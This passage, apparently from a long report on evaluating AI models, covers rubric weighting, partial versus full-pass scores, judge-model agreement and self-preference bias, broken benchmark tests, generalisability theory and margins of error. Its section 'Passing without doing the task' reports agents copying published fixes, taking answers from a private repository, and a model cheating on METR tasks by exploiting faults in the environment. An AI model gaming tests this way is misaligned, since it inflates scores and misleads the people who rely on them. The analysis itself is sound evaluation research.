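If the report had also blamed a tenant without evidence, it would have scored 7 out of 15, or 47 per cent.

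The report meets four of the five positive criteria, so it would score 80 per cent without weights and fail under a rule that requires every criterion. The weights also reflect the evaluator's opinion of how much a wrong total matters. If the criterion for a correct total had a weight of 20 instead of 5, the same report would score 33 per cent. The chart gets full marks because it matches the spreadsheet, even though the spreadsheet's total is wrong.

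Longer tasks need far more criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code themselves. The researchers spent several weeks on each paper's rubric, which they wrote with one of that paper's authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total. Each rubric is a tree, and the score for each group of criteria is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose the property report's rubric had two branches, figures with a weight of 3 and presentation with a weight of 1. A report that earned 50 per cent on figures and 100 per cent on presentation would score (3 × 50 + 1 × 100) ÷ 4, or 62.5 per cent.

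PaperBench gives some credit for code that looks correct, more if the code runs, and the rest if it produces the paper's results. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version in which the grader only reads the code. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so code that looked right was a fairly poor predictor of whether the agent had reproduced the paper.

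### Partial credit and full passes

A model can meet nearly all the criteria and still hardly ever hand in a faultless piece of work. If a task has n independent criteria and a model meets each one with probability p, then

full-pass rate = pⁿ

A model that independently meets each of 20 criteria 90 per cent of the time has an average partial score of 90 per cent, but a full-pass rate of only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the rate for each criterion rises to 95 per cent, the full-pass rate triples to 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it reaches 82 per cent. A headline score based on full passes can therefore jump when the model has improved only slightly on each criterion.

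In practice, criteria are rarely independent, because one mistake often causes several others. If a model failed every criterion on a tenth of its tasks and none on the rest, it would meet each criterion 90 per cent of the time and fully pass 90 per cent of the tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports both kinds of score. It has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and the average task has 27 checkpoints. In the June 2026 results below, models could take several actions at a time.

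| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but 5 points lower on full completion, a difference of about six tasks. Someone who planned to finish the work anyway would have little reason to prefer either model, but someone who needed a finished claim would prefer Opus 4.7.

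The table also shows that success is strongly concentrated in certain tasks. If an agent had a 55 per cent chance of meeting each of 27 independent checkpoints, it would complete a task about once in ten million attempts. Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks, so it must have done some very well and others badly. Task length explains part of this difference. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

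Readers can't compare a full-completion score with a partial score, and even two scores of the same kind may cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, used a later release of OSWorld 2.0 and only the 82 tasks that run offline. One of those tasks failed to start properly, and the researchers scored it as zero.

### Agreement between graders

Graders can disagree about whether a piece of work meets a criterion, even with a detailed rubric. The percentage of verdicts on which they agree can be high through chance alone. If two graders each mark 90 per cent of criteria as met, but choose them at random, they will agree on about 82 per cent of verdicts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

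Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two graders agree on 90 per cent of criteria and chance agreement is 82 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had marked only half the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

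*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses an AI model to score other systems' work. This judge model agreed with legal experts on 79 per cent of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items.

Kappa can look alarmingly low when nearly every verdict is the same. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge model and the researchers agreed on 102 of 105 answers (97 per cent) when assessing whether a model had described its own work accurately. The judge marked all 105 as accurate, including the three that weren't, so kappa is zero. Three cases are too few to show how often the judge would miss inaccurate descriptions, and an evaluator who wanted to know would have to collect more inaccurate examples.

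### How well judge models agree with experts

Evaluators use judge models mainly because human grading is slow. Experts needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, while a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded one for about $66. Starace and colleagues compared their judge with human graders using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect verdicts. The researchers considered it a reasonable substitute for a human grader, though a judge with that score still makes many mistakes over thousands of criteria.

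Medical studies report similar agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports a median agreement between judge models and experts of 83 per cent across 13 studies, and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. But these numbers depend on which experts the judge has to match. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent.

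A judge's average agreement with humans can also hide poor agreement on particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the person for help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished what the person had said. A majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74, no better than the best single judge's 0.75.

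Judge models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal work, the four judge models ranked the tested models in almost the same order. The ranking therefore probably did not depend on the choice of judge, but all four could make the same mistakes in assessing legal writing, and only a comparison with lawyers' assessments would reveal that.

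*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 21 judge models and about 541,000 verdicts. The best judges agreed with people on about 85 per cent of the paired chatbot answers in MT-Bench, but their kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was only about 0.5. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 85 per cent leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

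They also found that a judge's good results on one set of tasks did not guarantee good results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. An evaluator who plans to use a judge on property reports should therefore compare its verdicts with property managers' verdicts on such reports, criterion by criterion.

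### Length, position and family

Early judge models often preferred longer answers, but recent ones seem to have mostly stopped doing so. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 models. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that longer answers gained no advantage when judges used a rubric.

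Some judges in the same comparison favoured answers in one position, first or second, regardless of their content. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within half a percentage point of an even split. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also highly consistent when they judged the same pairs again, so repeating a judgement would not have exposed the bias. Evaluators can detect it by swapping the order of the answers.

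A preference for work by the judge itself, or by models from the same company, is harder to remove. A judge may rate its own work highly because the work is good, so researchers need to know the correct verdicts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, started with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. Looking only at criteria that the work had failed, they calculated

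self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing own work ÷ rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97 per cent of all its verdicts were correct. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

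Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion has a weight that the judge doesn't see, and some criteria carry penalties. Many are matters of opinion, such as whether a reply has the right tone, so the researchers used the majority vote of a panel of five judges from different model families as the reference. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than the panel did. The bias was worse for criteria that carry penalties and for topics such as communication. Not every judge showed it, and Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own answers than on other models'.

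Judge models favored their own answers much more in pairwise comparisons than when scoring with rubrics, perhaps because pairwise comparison places the judge's own answer next to another model's. A panel of judges from several model families reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it.

Later studies disagree about how common it is for judges to favour answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher on average than other judges did. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when they were given no rubric and asked only about overall quality. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no such pattern. Its GPT-5.6 Luna judges gave Luna's own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Both results may be correct, because the second study had only one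 model from each family and the two studies used different tasks.

A bias of 4 points could decide which of two leading models comes first. Anyone using judge models to compare different companies' models should therefore choose judges from several companies and publish each judge's scores separately. OSWorld 2.0 limits the problem by using judge models for only 11.5 per cent of the total score and having them answer yes-or-no checklists instead of giving open-ended marks.

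### Code that passes its tests

Software tasks are common in AI evaluation partly because writing style doesn't affect the results of automated tests. But code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR first examined this in a small review by its own staff, covering 18 tasks and one model. For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a shared program, from three of the projects used in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them.

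The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR treated that rate as the one a perfect model could expect to reach, and divided each model's approval rate by it. A model with a 34 per cent approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Models scored on average 24 points lower when maintainers graded the changes than when the automatic tests did. The maintainers objected to some changes for poor style, and to others because they broke another part of the program or didn't solve the original problem.

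METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after the maintainer's comments, and clearer instructions might have prevented many of the style faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. The results do show that a 60 per cent score on SWE-bench Verified did not mean a model could produce acceptable fixes for 60 per cent of faults.

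Tests can also reject good code. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and OpenAI checked these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each one, which gave 249. The defects were of four main kinds:

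- tests that insist on details the instructions don't mention
- instructions that leave out a requirement
- tests that cover too little, so incomplete work passes
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour

The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to choose weak tests as a task's main fault. Weak tests inflate scores while the other three defects mostly lower them, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting 30 per cent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its coding index in mid-June.

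In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the original tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66 per cent of the set. But 223 of the repairs changed only the files that run the grading, so the total doesn't mean that OpenAI's estimate was far too low. The most common fault in the tasks' content, and the main defect in 141 tasks, was a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions never stated. When engineers rewrote instructions after the audit, a second engineer who had not seen the original tried the task from the new text alone. The researchers kept the change only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

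On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9 per cent. The new instructions are fairer, but they give more detail than a colleague's request usually would. Opus 5's score is therefore good evidence that it can carry out well-specified changes, but weaker evidence that it can work out what an unclear request means.

### Passing without doing the task

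A model can also pass by finding the answer instead of doing the work. SWE-bench Pro's tasks come from public projects whose maintainers have already fixed the bugs, so an agent with internet access can look for the published fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports what happened when the software company Cursor blocked access to both the internet and the part of each project's history that contained the fix.

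| Model | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Cursor closed both routes at the same time, so the results don't show how much internet access alone contributed. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point. Cursor sells a programming tool and promotes its own private benchmark, which gives it a reason to criticise public ones, though its own model's score fell the most.

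An AI auditor examined the runs and concluded that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63 per cent of its successes. Those successes would account for about 55 points of its 87.1 per cent score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer look up fixes, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without them. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another leading model, which copied published solutions on 351 tasks it had solved. It still solved 237 of them when the code-hosting site GitHub was blocked. For some of these, it may have relied on fixes it remembered from training, which no network restriction can prevent.

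If a model can look up the fix for a fault, a test can't show whether it could repair one that nobody has fixed. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI therefore runs the benchmark without network access and deletes the project history that follows each fault report.

Answers can also leak from private sources. *SlackBench* (2026) gave agents an access token for a private code repository that also held the benchmark's answers. In rare cases, agents went to the repository and took the answers.

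METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The estimate of Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

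| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the tasks on which Sol cheated as failures can understate its ability, because it might have completed some of them honestly. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a strong model. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

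The cheating is still evidence about Sol. An employer who gives a model a goal and a way to check it would want to know that the model may pass the check without doing the work. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a rate measured in one test may not hold in another.

Evaluators can keep some tests hidden to check whether an agent followed the specification or only wrote code to pass the tests it could see. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents can see one set of tests while they write a program, and the researchers then run a second, hidden set. The hidden tests add no requirements, but they combine features that the visible tests cover separately. A much lower pass rate on the hidden tests suggests that the agent wrote its code for the visible ones. A small drop doesn't prove that the program is correct, because the hidden tests are limited too.

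### Fixed answer keys

A question with a fixed answer avoids most of these difficulties. If the evaluator asks only for the repair total and the key gives £58,000, the same answer always gets the same mark, regardless of who wrote it or how well. This is an advantage when two models are close enough that a judge's preference could reverse their order.

The answer key contains only the final answer, so a model that found the duplicate invoice gets the same mark as one that missed it and made a second mistake that canceled the first. The mark also doesn't measure whether the owner could follow the explanation. If the question doesn't specify whether cleaning the gutters counts as a repair, a sensible answer that differs from the key is marked wrong.

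An answer key also leaves out what a system did along the way. OSWorld 2.0 adds separate safety checks for this reason. In one example, an agent uploads a project as requested but includes a secret access key that it should have removed. Someone who checked only that the upload had worked would give the agent full marks.

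## How many tasks a reliable score needs

Even if graders always agreed, a score would depend on which tasks the evaluator set. Suppose a model writes a good report on repair costs but a poor budget for next year, both for the same block of flats. An evaluator who set only the report would rate the model much higher than one who set only the budget.

Generalisability theory, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats a score as one sample of the many scores the same person could have received with other tasks, on another day or from another rater. A tester estimates how much tasks, days and raters each add to the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The tester can then predict how reliable a longer test would be before giving it.

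### The parts of a score

In *Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan explains the method with invented figures for a writing test. Each person writes about several topics, and several raters mark every essay.

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | Some people write better than others |
| Task | 0.06 | Some topics are harder for everyone |
| Rater | 0.02 | Some raters are stricter with everyone |
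| Person by task | 0.15 | People do well on different topics |
| Person by rater | 0.04 | Raters prefer different people's writing |
| Task by rater | 0.00 | Raters are strict about different topics |
| Everything else | 0.12 | Remaining variation, including chance |

If everyone writes about the same hard topic, it lowers all their marks equally and doesn't affect the ranking. The person-by-task interaction is the variance that arises when people are good at different tasks, and it does affect the ranking. The interaction is zero if Ann writes better than Ben by the same margin on every topic. But if Ann is better on sport and Ben on history, their ranking on a one-topic test depends partly on which topic the tester sets.

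The generalisability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a test ranks people:

coefficient = person variance ÷ (person variance + error variance)

When scores are used to rank people, the error is the sum of the person-by-task interaction, the person-by-rater interaction and the residual. Averaging over more tasks or raters reduces this error. With three topics and two raters, the error is 0.15 ÷ 3 + 0.04 ÷ 2 + 0.12 ÷ 6 = 0.09, and the coefficient is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

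That design produces six marks per person. Six topics with one rater also produce six marks and would give a coefficient of 0.75, but one topic with six raters would give only 0.59. When the person-by-task interaction is large, adding tasks raises the coefficient more than adding raters does.

If the tester wants to know whether someone meets a fixed standard, hard topics and strict raters matter too. In Brennan's example, counting them raises the error to 0.12 and lowers the coefficient to 0.68. A claim that a model "can do 60 per cent of this work" is about a fixed standard, while a claim that it beats another model is about ranking.

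### Pupils, riflemen and engine rooms

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied the theory to performance tests in schools and the American armed forces. Pupils worked out which of three paper towels held the most water, or used batteries and bulbs to identify the contents of sealed boxes. Marine Corps riflemen set up a helicopter landing zone and gave first aid. Navy machinist's mates read gauges and ran equipment in a ship's engine room.

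| Test | People | Variance from person-by-task interaction | Coefficient for one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy engine room | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Trained raters added almost no error in any of the five, although critics of performance tests had worried mainly about inconsistent marking. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater might be enough. The scores were unreliable because pupils' performance varied from task to task, and a pupil who did well with the paper towels could easily do badly in an experiment on where sow bugs prefer to live.

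Unlike the other science tasks, the California tasks told pupils which steps to take. This may be one reason the California test needed fewer tasks, though the pupils also differed. Pupils' results varied considerably even among the six sealed boxes, so making tasks more alike doesn't remove the interaction.

*Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (Linn, Burton and colleagues, 1995) later found the same pattern with less consistent raters and longer tasks, which took one to three hours each. On nearly all the tasks, raters gave exactly the same mark only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, yet the choice of tasks still caused more error than the raters did. The best of six sets of long tasks would have needed eight tasks and two raters to reach a reliability of 0.80, and the worst would have fallen short even with 15 tasks. Each set had only 37 to 63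 pupils, so the figures for any one set are rough.

### Calculating the number of tasks

A tester who knows the coefficient for one task, g, can estimate how many tasks would bring it to 0.80. Take the person variance as g and the error as 1 − g, so that they add up to 1. Averaging over n tasks divides the error by n:

coefficient for n tasks = g ÷ (g + (1 − g) ÷ n)

Setting this equal to 0.8 and solving for n gives

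n = 0.8(1 − g) ÷ (0.2g)

For the mathematics test, g is 0.21, so n is 0.8 × 0.79 ÷ (0.2 × 0.21), or about 15. A target of 0.90 would require about 34 tasks.

The formula gives about 29 tasks for the riflemen, whereas Shavelson and colleagues report 35. The formula assumes that all the error shrinks as the tester adds tasks, but the error from a rater's preference for certain people doesn't, so it matters more in a test with many tasks. If such preferences made up just half a per cent of the variance that affects the ranking, the number of tasks needed would rise to 35.

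Linn (1993), in *Educational Assessment*, estimates how long the Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, would have to be to reach a reliability of 0.90 if they contained only their written problems. The estimates range from an hour and a quarter for physics to 13 hours for European history. Linn also found that longer problems did not produce more consistent results. An evaluator with a fixed number of hours will therefore usually get a more reliable score from many short tasks than from a few long ones, though long tasks may still be needed if the test is meant to measure the ability to sustain long work.

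### The same task on another day

Shavelson and colleagues also gave 186 pupils two science tasks in four forms: an experiment scored by an observer, the pupil's notebook scored by a rater, a computer simulation, and short questions. Agreement between two forms averaged 0.42, where 1 would mean that they ranked pupils identically. Observation and notebook scores correlated at 0.84 on one task and 0.71 on the other, but the other pairs of forms agreed less. The researchers concluded that a notebook could replace an observer, while simulations and short questions might measure something else.

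Most of these pupils had done each task only once in each form. A pupil who did badly in the sow-bug experiment could have had a lasting weakness at that kind of task or just a bad morning. A small part of the 1993 study gave limited evidence for the second explanation. Twenty-six pupils did two tasks in May and again in October, and 59 per cent of the variance came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. Lasting differences between tasks accounted for 32 per cent.

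In 1997 Cronbach and three colleagues pointed out that the main results had confounded task with occasion. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 correction, re-analysed the data and found that both contributed to the variability. It also found that the computer simulation could replace the observer about as well as the notebook could, and that variation in pupils' results limited all three methods. This fits the earlier figures, in which only 3 per cent of the variance came from pupils doing consistently better with one form of test on both tasks. The 0.42 is therefore weak evidence that different formats measure different abilities.

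The correction matters for test design because sorting tasks into similar groups and sampling from each group is an easy way to reduce error from the choice of tasks. This method does not reduce error from day-to-day changes in results.

### Repeated runs

An AI model's output is partly random, and a chance choice early in a long task can change everything that follows. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A single run of each model could have put either one far ahead of the other.

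Averaging over many tasks removes part of this variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, using three models in two harnesses. A model's total score still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. They warned that a reported improvement of two or three points might be noise.

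Repeating the same tasks only helps up to a point. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. They split the uncertainty in a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between problems + variance between runs ÷ R) ÷ N

Increasing the number of runs of each problem, R, reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs, while increasing the number of problems, N, also reduces the error that comes from the choice of problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14 per cent for the median model and 23 per cent for the most variable one. This is because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80 per cent of problems, which left little variation between runs to average out.

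Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature setting, which makes models more consistent, and each answer was a single program. Results on long tasks with many actions probably vary more between runs, as they did on the expense claim, so repeating runs would help more there. Zhou and colleagues also calculated that, for these 99 problems, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one more answer. A new office task written by an expert will often cost far more than that.

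A common mistake is to treat five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that this made the margin of error about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, the margin was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation counted differences in difficulty between problems as noise. With correct margins for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

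### Margins of error

If a model passes or fails each task and attempts it once, the 95 per cent margin around a score p on n tasks is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin covers both the choice of tasks and the randomness of a single run, provided the tasks are a random sample. The margins in this table are calculated for a score of 50 per cent, where they are widest.

| Test | Tasks | Margin at 50 per cent |
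|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 10 points |
| GDPval, published tasks | 220 | 7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4 points |
| MMLU | About 14,000 | Under 1 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. To reach a margin of one point, AA-Briefcase would need about 9,600 tasks instead of 91. Scores for parts of a benchmark are much less certain than the total score. GDPval has five published tasks per occupation, so a pass-or-fail score for property managers alone would have a margin of more than 40 points.

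The formula is inaccurate for scores near zero. Claude Fable 5 fully met the criteria on about three of the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks, and a method suited to low scores gives a range of about 1 to 9 per cent for its true success rate. The model was clearly far from reliable on this work, but the result doesn't show whether it would succeed on one task in a hundred or one in eleven.

The margins also hold only if tasks are independent, but AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four projects. A model that misreads one project's files may fail many of that project's tasks. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the margin would grow from 10 points to about 18. SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness because its 500 repairs come from 12 software projects.

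Comparing two models on the same tasks can be more precise than either score, because a task that both pass or both fail doesn't affect the difference. Suppose one model passes 50 of 91 tasks and another passes 44, a lead of 6.6 points. If their results differ on only ten tasks, the margin of error on that lead is about 6.7 points. If they differ on 40, it is nearly 14. How many tasks they differ on reflects the person-by-task interaction, with models in place of people. Totals don't show this number, so evaluators should also publish results for each task.

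METR estimates a model's time horizon from how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, but it has few long tasks, where its measurements matter most. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A model that succeeds on half of all such tasks would pass at least four of these five by luck about a fifth of the time. METR considers its estimates of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

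Losing a few long tasks can make an estimate almost useless, as METR found when it left out the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. More long tasks would help, but a person has to complete each one to establish how long it takes. Timing one person on 91 tasks of 16 hours each would take 1,456 hours of skilled work.

### Judge models as raters

Shavelson's raters had trained on the same scoring rules and agreed closely about which pupils did better. AI judges can differ about which models do better, and adding questions doesn't average out one judge's lasting preference. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out the limit that this places on a benchmark with one judge. However many questions it has, the coefficient can't exceed

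system variance ÷ (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

Anand estimated these variances from 350,000 verdicts by nine judge models, which scored 14 models with three prompts each. With all nine judges, one of which was deliberately weak, the limit was 0.60 on the chatbot questions of MT-Bench. With only the six current judges, it was just under 0.80 on MT-Bench and above 0.80 on the other three sets of questions. The limit therefore depends heavily on the choice of judges, but the algebra shows that a limit exists.

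Changing the judging method can help more than adding judges. When judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, and saw both orders, Anand's limit rose to 0.986. Both orders were needed because a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Shavelson's advice to use one good rater and spend the money on tasks may hold for AI judges that compare answers, but it can fail for those that score each answer separately.

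A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't affect their ranking, but it does affect any claim about how good they are. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in strictness between judges accounted for over 94 per cent of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score in the standard set-up. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare even when the questions are identical.

### A few related models

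The school studies had dozens or hundreds of pupils who differed widely, while an AI comparison may have ten models, several from the same company and all trained on much of the same text. The coefficient depends on how much the test-takers differ, so it falls when they are alike, even if the test is just as precise. Nearly all of the 26 pupils tested in May and October scored high on one task, which partly explains why its coefficient was only 0.04.

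The same happens with leading models. When Anand kept only ten current ones, differences between systems made up 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variance on three of the four sets of questions. An estimate of that variance from so few models is very uncertain. For AI, a margin of error in points is usually more useful than a coefficient, because it doesn't depend on which other models the evaluator tested. Anand found that the smallest difference the benchmarks could reliably detect at their usual lengths was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement among 60 he collected from published papers was 0.28.

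Shavelson and colleagues also calculated that five tasks would be enough to rank schools if 100 pupils in each school did them, because the pupils' individual strengths average out. This averaging doesn't happen across a hundred runs of one model, because every run starts with the same strengths and gaps.

More fundamentally, the calculations treat the tasks as a random sample of the work the evaluator cares about, and few benchmarks are. Students collected MMLU's questions from whatever they could find online, and GDPval leaves out work that needs a phone call or a company's own software. Adding more tasks chosen in the same way narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias in the score.

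In the earlier example, leaked questions raised a model's score from 60 to 74 per cent. With 14,000 questions, the margin of error around 74 would be about 0.7 points, far too narrow to include 60. An unbiased test of 91 unseen tasks would usually give a score closer to 60, even with a margin of error of 10 points.

### Information per minute and per dollar

Short questions can produce a reliable score in less time than longer tasks. A multiple-choice science test typically has about 40 questions, according to Shavelson and colleagues. A 40-question test reaches 0.80 if each question has a coefficient of 0.09, well below the 0.32 for one California task. At one minute per question, the test would take 40 minutes. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that the California tasks, at about 15 minutes each, would need two and a half hours to reach 0.80.

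Written answers may add little information to a test that also has multiple-choice questions. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) found that the written sections of the Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and American history gave little information beyond what the multiple-choice sections provided. *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) found that the two kinds of sections measured mostly the same proficiency on tests in chemistry and computer science.

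If that is true, an examiner who pays people to read essays gets a less precise measurement of the same thing. *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* (Wainer and Thissen, 1993) is about how to weight the two sections. When both measure the same ability, weighting each section in inverse proportion to its error variance gives the most reliable total. If the essays have four times the error variance of the multiple-choice questions, they should count for a fifth of the total.

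The difference in cost is even larger for AI. A program can mark 14,000 MMLU answers almost for free, while GDPval needed 1,980 expert comparisons for each model at over an hour each, roughly a year's work for one person. An evaluator could hardly use expert graders to track dozens of models every month.

But this argument depends on both formats measuring the same ability, and the evidence for that comes from pupils taking school exams. The question isn't settled even for those exams, and *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* (Wang, Drasgow and Liu, 2016) still described it as equivocal more than twenty years later. Written exam answers are much closer to multiple-choice questions than a week of office work is, so a close match between the two exam sections is weak support for replacing GDPval with a quiz.

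Another of Lukhele's results shows why information alone is a poor reason to choose a test. The exams let pupils choose some of the written questions they answered. Scoring pupils only on which questions they chose gave almost as much information as scoring their answers. That would be a bad way to grade chemistry, since pupils would soon learn which questions to pick.

High stakes can justify the expense of performance tasks. Linn cites a medical licensing test that needed at least eight simulated patients, each taking about an hour and a half, and considers the expense reasonable because incompetent doctors are dangerous. His other justification, that pupils learn from doing the tasks, doesn't apply to AI, because learning from test tasks is contamination.

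The choice between the formats depends on how closely the ability that the exam measures, call it E, is related to the ability the evaluator cares about:

correlation of exam score with target ability = correlation of E with target ability × √(exam's coefficient)

Suppose an exam has a coefficient of 0.95, but the ability it measures correlates at only 0.5 with skill at unfamiliar office work. Its scores then correlate with that skill at 0.49, and lengthening the exam could not raise this above 0.5. If performance tasks measure the skill directly and g is 0.21, as in the school mathematics study, scores from two tasks would correlate with the skill at 0.59 and scores from ten at 0.85. If the ability the exam measures instead correlated at 0.9 with the skill, exam scores would correlate with the skill at 0.88, slightly higher than scores from the ten tasks, and the exam would cost much less.

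## Whether exam scores predict performance at work

An exam can replace a set of expensive office tasks only if the ability it measures is closely related to skill at the work. People who say that exam scores predict performance at work can mean any of three claims:

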